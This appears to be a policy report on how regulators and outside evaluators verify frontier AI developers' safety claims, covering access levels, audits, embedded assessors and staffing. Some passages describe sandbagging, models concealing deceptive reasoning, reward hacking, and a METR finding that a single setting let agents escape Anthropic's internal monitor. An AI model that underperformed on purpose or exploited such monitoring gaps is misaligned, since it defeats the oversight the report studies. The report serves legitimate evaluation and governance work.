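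An investigator can check an existing report against the developer's and the victim's network logs. The victim's logs are especially valuable because the developer does not control them. Gaps in a report can be accidental. For example, Anthropic's first search for incidents like these missed a set of relevant records.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk require developers to report serious incidents, with shorter deadlines for more severe ones. In February, Christoph (2026) pointed out in *The EU's Real AI Leverage* that the Commission had published a standard reporting form but had not fully specified which incidents count as serious. An official could therefore check that a company had completed the form, but might be unable to show that a company that filed nothing should have reported an incident. Christoph recommended that the AI Office publish a list of incident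 types by the end of 2026.

### "Trust but verify"

SB 53 follows a "trust but verify" approach, which Bommasani and colleagues set out in a report that Governor Newsom requested. They recommended that companies publish information about their models and that the state support this with whistleblower protections, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explain the reasoning. A legislature that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later rules. It trusts developers, which have much of the expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and it gives public bodies a role in verifying what they say. (One of the report's writers has since joined the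 state office that receives incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.)

So far, the law has increased trust more than it has improved verification. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law includes no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The dispute over risk tiers began in a similar way, when a watchdog read OpenAI's documents. The Carnegie report also concludes that California needs stronger evaluation capacity and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

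Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in safety frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. The two OpenAI disputes suggest that a framework should at least specify, for each promise, which models it covers, what result triggers it, what the company will then do, and what it will publish. If OpenAI's framework had specified whether a high cyber rating was enough to trigger the extra safeguards, nobody would have had to argue about the wording. But specific promises are easier to break, so a cautious legal department may promise less. Details of weapons tests could also help attackers, so developers should give those to the state in confidence.

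A more basic objection is that companies write the standards they are held to. ARI argues that developers should contribute their expertise but not set safety standards alone, because they may benefit from weak oversight. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, has said that SB 53 does little more than require companies to adopt a plan of their choice and be honest about it. The best defence of this approach is that thresholds written by the legislature would soon have been out of date.

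That defence justifies letting developers write their own frameworks, but not letting them decide afterwards what the words meant, as OpenAI tried to do with GPT-5.3-Codex. When a contract is ambiguous, courts often interpret it against the party that drafted it. If regulators interpreted safety frameworks the same way, developers would no longer benefit from vague wording, and the state would not have to set any technical thresholds. But only minimum standards set by someone else would stop a developer from making clear promises that are too weak.

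## Giving evaluators enough access

The Midas Project could see that OpenAI's reports contained no risk tiers, but it could not tell whether OpenAI had assigned any, because only the company had access to the relevant records. The conclusions an evaluator can reach depend on what the developer lets it see, so a law that requires an evaluation or an audit has to specify how much access the evaluator or auditor gets.

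### What an evaluator can conclude at each depth

Anyone with an account can test the public product and check claims about what customers get, such as "the released chatbot refuses requests for help with biological weapons". Nobody could confirm that claim from the developer's documents alone. But when a filter blocks a request, the tester can't tell whether the model could have answered without the filter. Limits on how many requests an account may send can also make a sample of 299 hard to reach. This testing also can't start until the model is on sale.

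To check a developer's claim that a model would be harmless even if its filter failed, an evaluator needs a version without the filter, preferably one that the developer has not trained to refuse. When METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it access to the final model, a version without guardrails, and the model's raw reasoning. METR used an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model. Raw reasoning helps an evaluator distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that can but does not. METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before publishing its account of the test.

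A tester who sees only a model's answers cannot tell whether a low score reflects real inability or *sandbagging*, which is underperforming on purpose. Checking this takes access to the model's internals. The evaluator can train the model further on examples of the task (*fine-tuning*), which may bring out an ability that prompting did not. The evaluator can also examine the model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes between reading a prompt and replying, for signs of sandbagging. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have used full internal access to uncover hidden behaviour in models whose weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) are public. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried this on a closed model.

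Even limited internal access can save evaluators a lot of work. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who can only send prompts needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. But a model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or part of one). If the developer reveals those probabilities, the evaluator can calculate how likely the answer is without waiting for it to appear, by adding up the natural logarithms of its tokens' probabilities. If the sum for a 20-token answer is −9.2, the model's chance of writing it is e^−9.2, or about 1 in 10,000. This figure covers only that exact wording, so the evaluator still needs to sample responses to find out how often the model gives the same help in other words.

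Some claims concern how the developer made the model, for example that training did not teach it to deceive its overseers. Testing only the finished model is a poor way to check this, because such behaviour can grow during training and then become hidden once the model learns to make its reasoning look innocent. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, gives the example of OpenAI's o3, whose rate of mentioning that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to over 20% during one phase of training. To check such a claim, an evaluator needs copies of the model saved at different points in training and a sample of the tasks on which the developer rewarded it. The copies are fairly easy to provide, since a developer can serve them over an API like any other model.

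Checking the claim "we monitor what our AI agents do inside the company" requires the deepest access, to staff and internal systems. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of its monitoring. The monitor covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and changing a single setting removed the label, so an agent could work unobserved. Because of a separate bug, the monitor also missed the helper agents that an agent starts for itself. METR called the first flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure. No test of the model alone would have found either flaw. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluator Apollo Research, adds that a misaligned model could do serious harm inside a company long before its release, so a test of the final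 version may come too late.

Deep access is of little use if evaluators don't have time to use it. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues found that outside evaluators had about a week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, evaluators can run their existing tests but can seldom design new ones or repeat those that failed.

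### Access Levels and AI Assurance Levels

Two proposals from January 2026 try to standardise these arrangements. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues define three levels of access for evaluators. At Access Level 1 (AL1), the evaluator can query the model over an API, switch filters off, read the raw reasoning and test versions that do not refuse. It also gets basic information, such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and which hazardous topics were in the training data. AL2 adds fine-tuning, token probabilities and a detailed description of the company's own tests. AL3 adds activations, a breakdown of the training data and the full internal reports. Evaluators get at least 20 business days at the first two levels and longer at the third.

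The Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access without defining it. The researchers intend the three access levels to match three standards the Code mentions: best practice, the state of the art, and "more innovative" methods. This is their interpretation, not an official one. They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and AL2 for models much more capable than their predecessors. They think frontier developers can already provide AL2.

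*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes the other scale, which has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit can give.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor can conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system over an API, with filters on or off; company statements and some documents | There are no glaring problems in that system | Practice may differ from the documents; the company may be hiding something |
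| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, samples of training and test logs, decision records, interviews across departments | The company did what it said in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; sustained concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and their weights, training data, any process or member of staff, continuous monitoring | Most concealment would have come to light | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware |
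| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | The company is not deceiving auditors in any way that matters | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues want every frontier audit to reach at least AAL-1, and the most advanced developers to move up to AAL-2 soon. They expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026. They judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet possible but might become so in early and late 2027, respectively, if investment began soon. They estimated, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year.

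The higher levels cover the whole company because an accurate assessment of one system can still give a wrong picture of the developer's overall risk. The flagship product might be well controlled while an internal version with wider permissions is not. The company might loosen a filter a week after the audit. Components that are safe separately can be dangerous together, for instance when an agent splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. Filters on the public service also give little protection if someone can steal the weights and run the model without them.

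The Illinois audit duty seems to require AAL-2. In one of Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusions for that level, the auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that the company had followed its release procedure, which is close to what SB 315 requires. At AAL-1, the auditor would be taking the company's word for much of this. The auditor's right to "reasonably necessary" materials doesn't specify a level of access, so a developer could look for an auditor who considers very little necessary. The developer would save little by doing so, because a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

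A contract should list the specific items an auditor can access as well as naming an access level, because the AAL and AL scales define their levels differently. Brundage and colleagues include *logits*, the raw scores used to calculate token probabilities, in AAL-1, while Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues treat them as deeper access than AL1 provides. The contract should also cover what happens when a company refuses access. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company withholds something without adequate justification, as financial auditors can. This would prevent a developer from improving its result by withholding its worst records.

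### The European Commission's power to demand access

In the EU, access no longer depends entirely on the developer's goodwill. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate models, use independent experts, and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Commission set out the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026. The regulation came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

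Under Article 2 of the regulation, the Commission's decision must specify the means and conditions of access and a deadline. It may also set minimum speeds, so a developer cannot comply by providing a connection too slow for testing. Access can include the model's weights, the infrastructure that runs it, and tools for inspecting and changing the system's state while it is running. It may also include every level of access the developer gives its own employees. The Commission can go straight to what the January proposals call AL3 if the purpose of the evaluation justifies it.

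The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging that could track the evaluation, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, supported this power when the regulation was in draft, because a developer that could watch the tests might adapt its model to them. But a developer also uses its logs to notice when a test has gone wrong. If they are off, the Commission's own logs may be the only record of the test, so the Commission will need to keep complete logs and watch for escapes itself.

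Outside experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain security protocols throughout their appointment. They must also be independent of the developer, which can send the Commission reasoned objections to a particular expert. The Commission can choose experts through an open call, from a standing list, by public procurement, or directly from the AI Act's scientific panel. A standing list could save a lot of time, which matters because a model may be out of date before a new selection procedure ends.

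Article 2 covers the model and the systems around it, but does not mention interviewing staff or sitting in on meetings. The Commission can demand documents separately, but evidence for a claim like "our engineers review every alert from the monitor" may be harder to get from documents than by having someone on site.

### Embedded assessors

An *embedded assessor* is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer with access close to that of an employee. Other industries have long had something similar. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at every plant, and federal bank examiners keep a permanent presence at institutions with assets above $500 billion.

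METR's three weeks at Anthropic were the first such assessment of a frontier developer. The second followed the attack on Hugging Face. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had behaved. OpenAI had agreed to two days but extended the visit so the evaluators could clear up questions and get more complete records. They still could not query the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data. Because there was so much material, they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

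In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators ongoing access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge. In a paper published the same month, Charnock, Williams and colleagues list seven questions that the parties to any such arrangement have to settle: what the assessor may examine, how it gathers information, how long it stays, when it comes, on what terms, what it publishes, and whom it alerts to a serious problem.

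They recommend that assessors examine at least the monitoring of internal agents, the restrictions on those agents, and the alignment of the models. Assessors should have the same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers, and the company should give a reason whenever it refuses a request. Assessment should be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive details but not embarrassing findings, and the assessor should say whether a redaction matters to its conclusions. A senior employee would be accountable for the company's response, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body. As the practice matures, the most serious ones would also go to the government.

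Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's four pilots |
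|---|---|---|
| Scope | Broad risk assessment | A separately agreed scope for each assessor |
| Access | Six staff, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team | On site, limited to what each scope requires |
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months for Apollo Research, six weeks for Transluce |
| Publication | METR publishes its results; Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently |
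| Redaction and delay | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

The two OpenAI pilots with published timetables have specific tasks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will look for models trying to subvert controls on themselves or their successors. The team will study whether training encourages this behavior, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether someone reading a model's reasoning could detect it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and *reward hacking* (gaming the scoring of a task).

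A narrow question is easier to answer in six weeks, and four specialist teams may know more between them than one general team. But an assessor with a fixed scope is less free to investigate an unexpected finding, and a problem outside every team's scope may go unexamined. METR's arrangement at Anthropic is better suited to finding problems that nobody thought to list, but Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

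NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilots as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, though he welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this. OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The pilots may still be a first step towards the access he promised.

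### Whether access produces evidence

Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. An evaluator's presence at a company does not by itself establish anything about the company. In the OpenAI investigation, for example, the evaluators had a huge quantity of records but no dependable way to read them all.

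Being close to the work can also distort what an assessor sees. Staff may censor themselves in meetings an outsider attends, or move sensitive conversations to channels the outsider can't read. Announced visits give a company time to prepare. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest unannounced checks where assessment is not continuous, but admit these are hard to organise when every visitor needs vetting and a company laptop.

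Still, the March pilot shows that access can produce very good evidence. Anyone with the same access could test METR's claim that changing one setting would hide an agent from Anthropic's monitor, and the company could test it again after the repair to see whether the flaw was gone. The finding therefore does not depend on trusting the assessor's judgement. Reports from embedded assessors would be more useful to a regulator if they separated findings that others can test from general impressions, and recorded which systems, people and documents the assessor saw.

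Evaluators will still need to use judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence METR could not publish had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it, so more access would not necessarily have resolved the uncertainty.

### Who sets the terms

A harder objection is that the company under assessment still decides what the assessor may do. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also doubts METR's independence and staffing. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

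METR's October assessment shows how much the terms matter even when both sides cooperate. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers, which may well be true, since the assessment examined how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. But the redactions prevent readers from checking METR's conclusions against that evidence.

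METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Apollo Research has a comparable right at OpenAI to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. These rights are worth insisting on. In June, by contrast, METR could publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol only with OpenAI's approval.

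A right to block publication would be much worse than a right to redact. Charnock, Williams and colleagues consider an exit clause that would let a developer block a report as long as the public learned that the assessment had taken place. They think it might persuade more companies to take part. But it would also let companies publish favorable reports and withhold unfavorable ones, as some New York employers did with their hiring audits.

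Enforcement works best when access doesn't depend on voluntary terms. The EU regulation and the Illinois Act both create a right to access that the developer cannot withdraw. Neither yet provides for a resident inspector, and Illinois gives its officials only the redacted report. Brundage and colleagues suggest that regulators should in some cases see the full version. If the Attorney General received it in confidence, the state could see the secrets that redactions keep from competitors.

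Voluntary arrangements can still help in the meantime. They show which kinds of access let evaluators find problems, and a legislature can copy the terms that worked. A company that has already hosted METR would also find it hard to argue that such access is impossible.

### Keeping secrets in

Developers worry that assessors will leak valuable information, either deliberately or by carrying what they learn to the next client. The second worry is plausible because METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Assessors may also overhear information unrelated to the assessment.

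Developers may also fear that an assessor's notes will end up in a lawsuit. After a data breach at the American bank Capital One, for example, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report on the incident. An agreement can require the assessor to warn the developer of a demand for its notes and ask the court to keep them confidential, but it can't guarantee that the court will agree. Developers have to accept some of this risk, because an assessment that could never produce an awkward document would have little value.

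Secure rooms are a well-tested way to reduce the risk of leaks. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, its team works in a lockable office with read-only access to the bank's systems. Companies discussing a merger use "clean rooms", where a small team can study confidential files but cannot take them away. An AI developer can take similar precautions by issuing assessors its own laptops, logging what they open, screening their notes before they leave, and requiring a waiting period before they join a competitor. Working on site can also be safer than remote testing, because nobody has to send login details for a sensitive model over the internet. But a company that controls assessors' laptops and notes can also see what they are looking for.

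Privacy-preserving software could let developers and evaluators work together without revealing their secrets to each other. A *secure enclave* is a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The developer puts in its model, the evaluator puts in its test questions, and only the agreed result comes out. According to Brundage and colleagues, OpenMined, which develops such tools, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems not in commercial use. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a company prove mathematically that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the data involved. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues think tools of this kind must become more efficient before evaluators can rely on them for large models.

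These tools suit tests that are fully specified in advance, such as running 299 secret requests against a known version of a model. They would not have helped METR find the setting that switched off Anthropic's monitor, because METR had to explore the system before it knew what to test. The secure room is still the better option for exploratory work like that.

### Staff who talk to evaluators

Assessors need employees to answer questions frankly, and a dispute at OpenAI shows how uncertain an employee's position can be. On 9 October 2026, the company announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and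 said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Informal conversations can reveal things that formal answers leave out. An employee may tell an on-site assessor about a concern they have never raised with management. Companies worry about this openness because someone may accidentally reveal sensitive information unrelated to the assessment.

A company is entitled to protect confidential information, and an employee could break a reasonable rule while talking to a legitimate evaluator. But if employees don't know what they're allowed to share, their safest course is to tell the evaluator as little as possible, and the evaluator won't know what it has missed.

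OpenAI's protocols for its November pilots include a section on discussions between employees and assessors. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest that agreements also preserve any applicable whistleblowing rights. It would also help to give staff and assessors the same written list of what employees may share, and to name a person who can rule quickly on doubtful cases. An employee who follows that person's ruling should not be disciplined for the conversation, even if the company later regrets what the assessor learned.

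## Who does the testing and how many people it takes

An evaluator with full access to a developer still needs enough skilled people to use that access. Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Chiodo said that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. He argued that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role.

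That standard makes sense for an audit of a whole company but is too strict for checking many single claims. An auditor who doesn't know how to train a model can still check whether an executive signed off on a test report before release. Judging whether the tests were any good requires that knowledge, and most people who have it work for developers.

### What each kind of evaluator does well

A developer's own teams see the most of a model. They can test it every day during training, and they know which results surprised their colleagues. But they are judging their employer's product, often with a release date approaching, and management decides what happens to their findings.

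Government institutes can use classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that a private evaluator can't lawfully hold without clearance. They also have no product to sell. But they hire slowly and depend on whoever is in office.

Non-profit evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce have done much of the best outside work on frontier models, including METR's discovery of flaws in Anthropic's internal monitoring. Each knows a few subjects in depth. But they are small, and a team of six working inside one company isn't available to another.

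Commercial auditors and consultancies are used to sampling records, interviewing staff and signing a formal opinion, which is much of what the Illinois audit involves. They can also grow quickly when a law creates demand. New York's hiring law produced over 100 published audits in about 16 months, but some were worthless.

Academic groups are best at finding out whether a test measures what people think it does, and they produce most of the evidence on this. They usually have to work with public products or published model weights, and their results can arrive after the models are out of date.

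| Provider | Access | Skill | Legal power | Funding | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own teams | Widest, at every stage of training | Highest on the company's own models | None; management decides | Company budget | Hours to days |
| Government institutes | By agreement in the UK and US, by right in the EU | Strong on national security | None in the UK and US; fines and withdrawal of models in the EU | Taxes | Weeks per test, but slow to hire |
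| Non-profit evaluators | By agreement, sometimes close to an employee's | Deep in a few subjects | None | Mainly donations and grants | Weeks to months, with few teams |
| Commercial auditors and consultancies | By contract, with a legal right to materials in Illinois | Strong on records and controls, uneven on models | None, though a law may require a company to hire them | Client fees | Months per audit, but quick to add staff |
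| Academic groups | Mostly public products and open models | Strong on methods and statistics | None | Research grants | Months to years |

No provider combines wide access, independence from the developer and the power to act, so any enforcement system will need several providers. The state also needs enough expertise of its own to tell good work from bad.

### The main public bodies

The UK has the strongest public testing team, the AI Security Institute, which reports having more than 100 technical staff, a budget of £66 million a year, and priority access to public computing programmes worth over £1.5 billion. It tests leading models before and after release, publishes tools such as Inspect, and has over £15 million for research grants. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute, nearly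 twice its existing annual budget. But the institute gets access to models by collaborating with the companies, so it could not make a reluctant developer hand one over.

Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, has a much smaller budget and has had an unstable year. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and specialists from other agencies can take part.

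The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's. The administration hired and fired one director within days in April. The next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now acting director. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead officials to tone down findings the industry dislikes, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and money.

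The count of 40 evaluations shows that a small government team can test many models, but not how thorough each test was. The Attorney General of Illinois and others who enforce state laws also can't use results that are unpublished. In June, a House committee approved a bill to write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would make the centre harder to abolish, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

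The EU has strong powers but few testers, the opposite of the UK's problem. The Commission can back the AI Office's powers with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before those powers took effect, a member of the European Parliament asked the Commission whether it could enforce its own rules. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports the Commission's answer that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of whom had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The others include lawyers, economists and administrators, and the European Commission's *European AI Office* lists units for robotics, health and promoting AI innovation alongside the ones that supervise developers.

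A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office's AI safety unit has only about a quarter of that number. The office as a whole has more than 140 staff, but not all of them supervise these models. Some lawyers in the compliance unit presumably do, so the gap may be somewhat smaller than the safety unit's size suggests. The office is also growing. In August, Nair reported for the news site Forkast that it was recruiting 40 contract staff, though these include legal officers and paralegals as well as technologists.

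Singapore made a university research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, its national AI safety institute. The centre's budget is hard to compare with those of other institutes because it also works on privacy and other subjects. It does not regulate developers. It has contributed to enforcement elsewhere mainly through work on testing methods in joint exercises with other countries' institutes.

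### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that gives more of the federal government's AI testing to its security agencies. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

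The agencies also had to design a voluntary arrangement with developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and help choose those partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or approval for new models.

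Under the American order, the government can expect at most 30 days, or about 21 working days. That is close to the 20 working days in the EU's Code of Practice, but the Code's figure is more like a minimum. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear what resources the technical work will need. The order also expands a federal hiring scheme for cybersecurity specialists, which may help a little.

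The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its errors. It proposes that federally funded research and development centres assess the models, while agencies with security clearance still make the final decision. These centres are non-profit laboratories that work mainly for the government under long-term agreements. Suitable ones include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, which the order leaves undefined.

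These centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and defence contracts, so the government could use them much sooner than it could hire a new team. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for income. They are less clearly independent of the NSA, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which sponsors the centres on the federation's list. An extra assessor would also use up some of the 30 days. The proposal would still be better than having one agency check itself, but it would do nothing about a developer that chose not to take part.

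### An illustrative staffing estimate

Six evaluators studied one subject in Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI, which gives a rough idea of how many people close examination takes. Suppose a regulator wanted the same coverage all year for three subjects (such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control) at six companies, the number that signed the White House accord. It would need 3 subjects × 6 companies × 6 evaluators = 108 evaluators.

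This is an illustration, and the answer depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Calculation | Full-time evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Three subjects, six companies, teams of six, all year | 3 × 6 × 6 | 108 |
| The same teams for four months a year, the length of Apollo's pilot | 108 × 4/12 | 36 |
| The same teams for six weeks a year, the length of Transluce's pilot | 108 × 6/52 | About 12 |
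| One team of six at each company covering every subject, all year | 6 × 6 | 36 |
| Five subjects instead of three, all year | 5 × 6 × 6 | 180 |
| Three subjects, all year, with a quarter of staff time going on leave, training and other work | 108 / 0.75 | 144 |

Short visits reduce staffing the most, but six weeks a year leaves 46 weeks in which a company could train and start using a new model without an assessor present. The single broad team resembles METR's arrangement at Anthropic, where six people cover many kinds of risk. Six people can't be experts in everything, so this option assumes they can call in outside specialists.

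The estimate of 108 assessors is about equal to the UK institute's reported minimum of 100 technical staff, who already have other work. It is more than two and a half times the 40 or so people in the EU's AI safety unit. Pour Demain's 160 supervisory staff would be enough, with 52 people left over for legal and other work. If the assessors spent a quarter of their time on other things, 144 would be needed, leaving only 16. The estimate covers only assessors inside frontier developers, not the people needed to write attacks on filters, run trials with volunteers, or inspect hiring tools and content labels.

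If each evaluator cost $300,000 a year, including salary, overheads and equipment, 108 evaluators would cost $32.4 million a year, or $5.4 million per company. The per-company figure is in line with Brundage and colleagues' estimate of several million dollars a year for the two highest levels of audit. The total is more than three times CAISSI's whole budget, but it is a small sum for companies of this size.

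So the main obstacle to reaching 108 is finding enough people with the right skills whom the developers have not already hired, rather than money. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators get too few resources. A rule that required full coverage immediately would probably spread the existing experts too thinly to find anything.

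### Competing with developers for staff

AI developers need people with the same skills as evaluators and can pay them more, often partly in shares. At the assumed cost of $300,000 a person, CAISSI's $10 million budget would pay for 33 people and leave almost nothing for computing. The computing for ARC Prize's tests of one model, GPT-6 Astra, on one benchmark cost about $359,000, equal to 3.6% of that budget.

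Public bodies also compete with one another for staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that at least two members of the EU office had moved to the UK institute that year. The UK institute had started with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the EU office, and its founders had freed it from much of the usual civil service bureaucracy.

The UK's experience suggests that a government can hire good people without matching developers' pay. The institute's chief technology officer used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute can offer early access to unreleased models, a great deal of computing power and direct influence on government, and few private jobs offer all three. An agency with no permanent director and no right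 to publish has much less to offer. Letting CAISSI publish again would cost almost nothing and might do more for recruitment than a modest pay rise.

Experience at an AI developer is useful to an evaluator, but moving between the two also creates loyalties to developers and hopes of a future job with them. Governments can't avoid these conflicts of interest entirely, because a ban on hiring from developers would exclude many of the people who know how frontier models work.

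### How far automation can stretch a small team

Evaluators already automate much of their work, and sharing software saves them from each building the same tools. Apollo Research replaced its own testing framework with the UK institute's, Inspect, after a three-month trial, partly to avoid duplicating effort (*Apollo is adopting Inspect*). A test written for Inspect can be used by both a government institute and a non-profit with little extra work.

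AI agents can also read more records than any human team could. But the agents that METR and Redwood Research used at OpenAI were often unreliable, so people have to check samples of both what the agents report and what they ignore.

Automation speeds up only part of an evaluator's job, which limits how many staff it saves. Suppose evaluators spend 40% of their time running tests and reading logs, and software makes that part five times as fast. The work then takes 0.60 + 0.40/5 = 0.68 of the original time, so the regulator needs about 73 evaluators instead of 108. Even if the software did that part instantly, the regulator would still need 65 people to interview staff, design new tests, investigate odd results and defend the findings.

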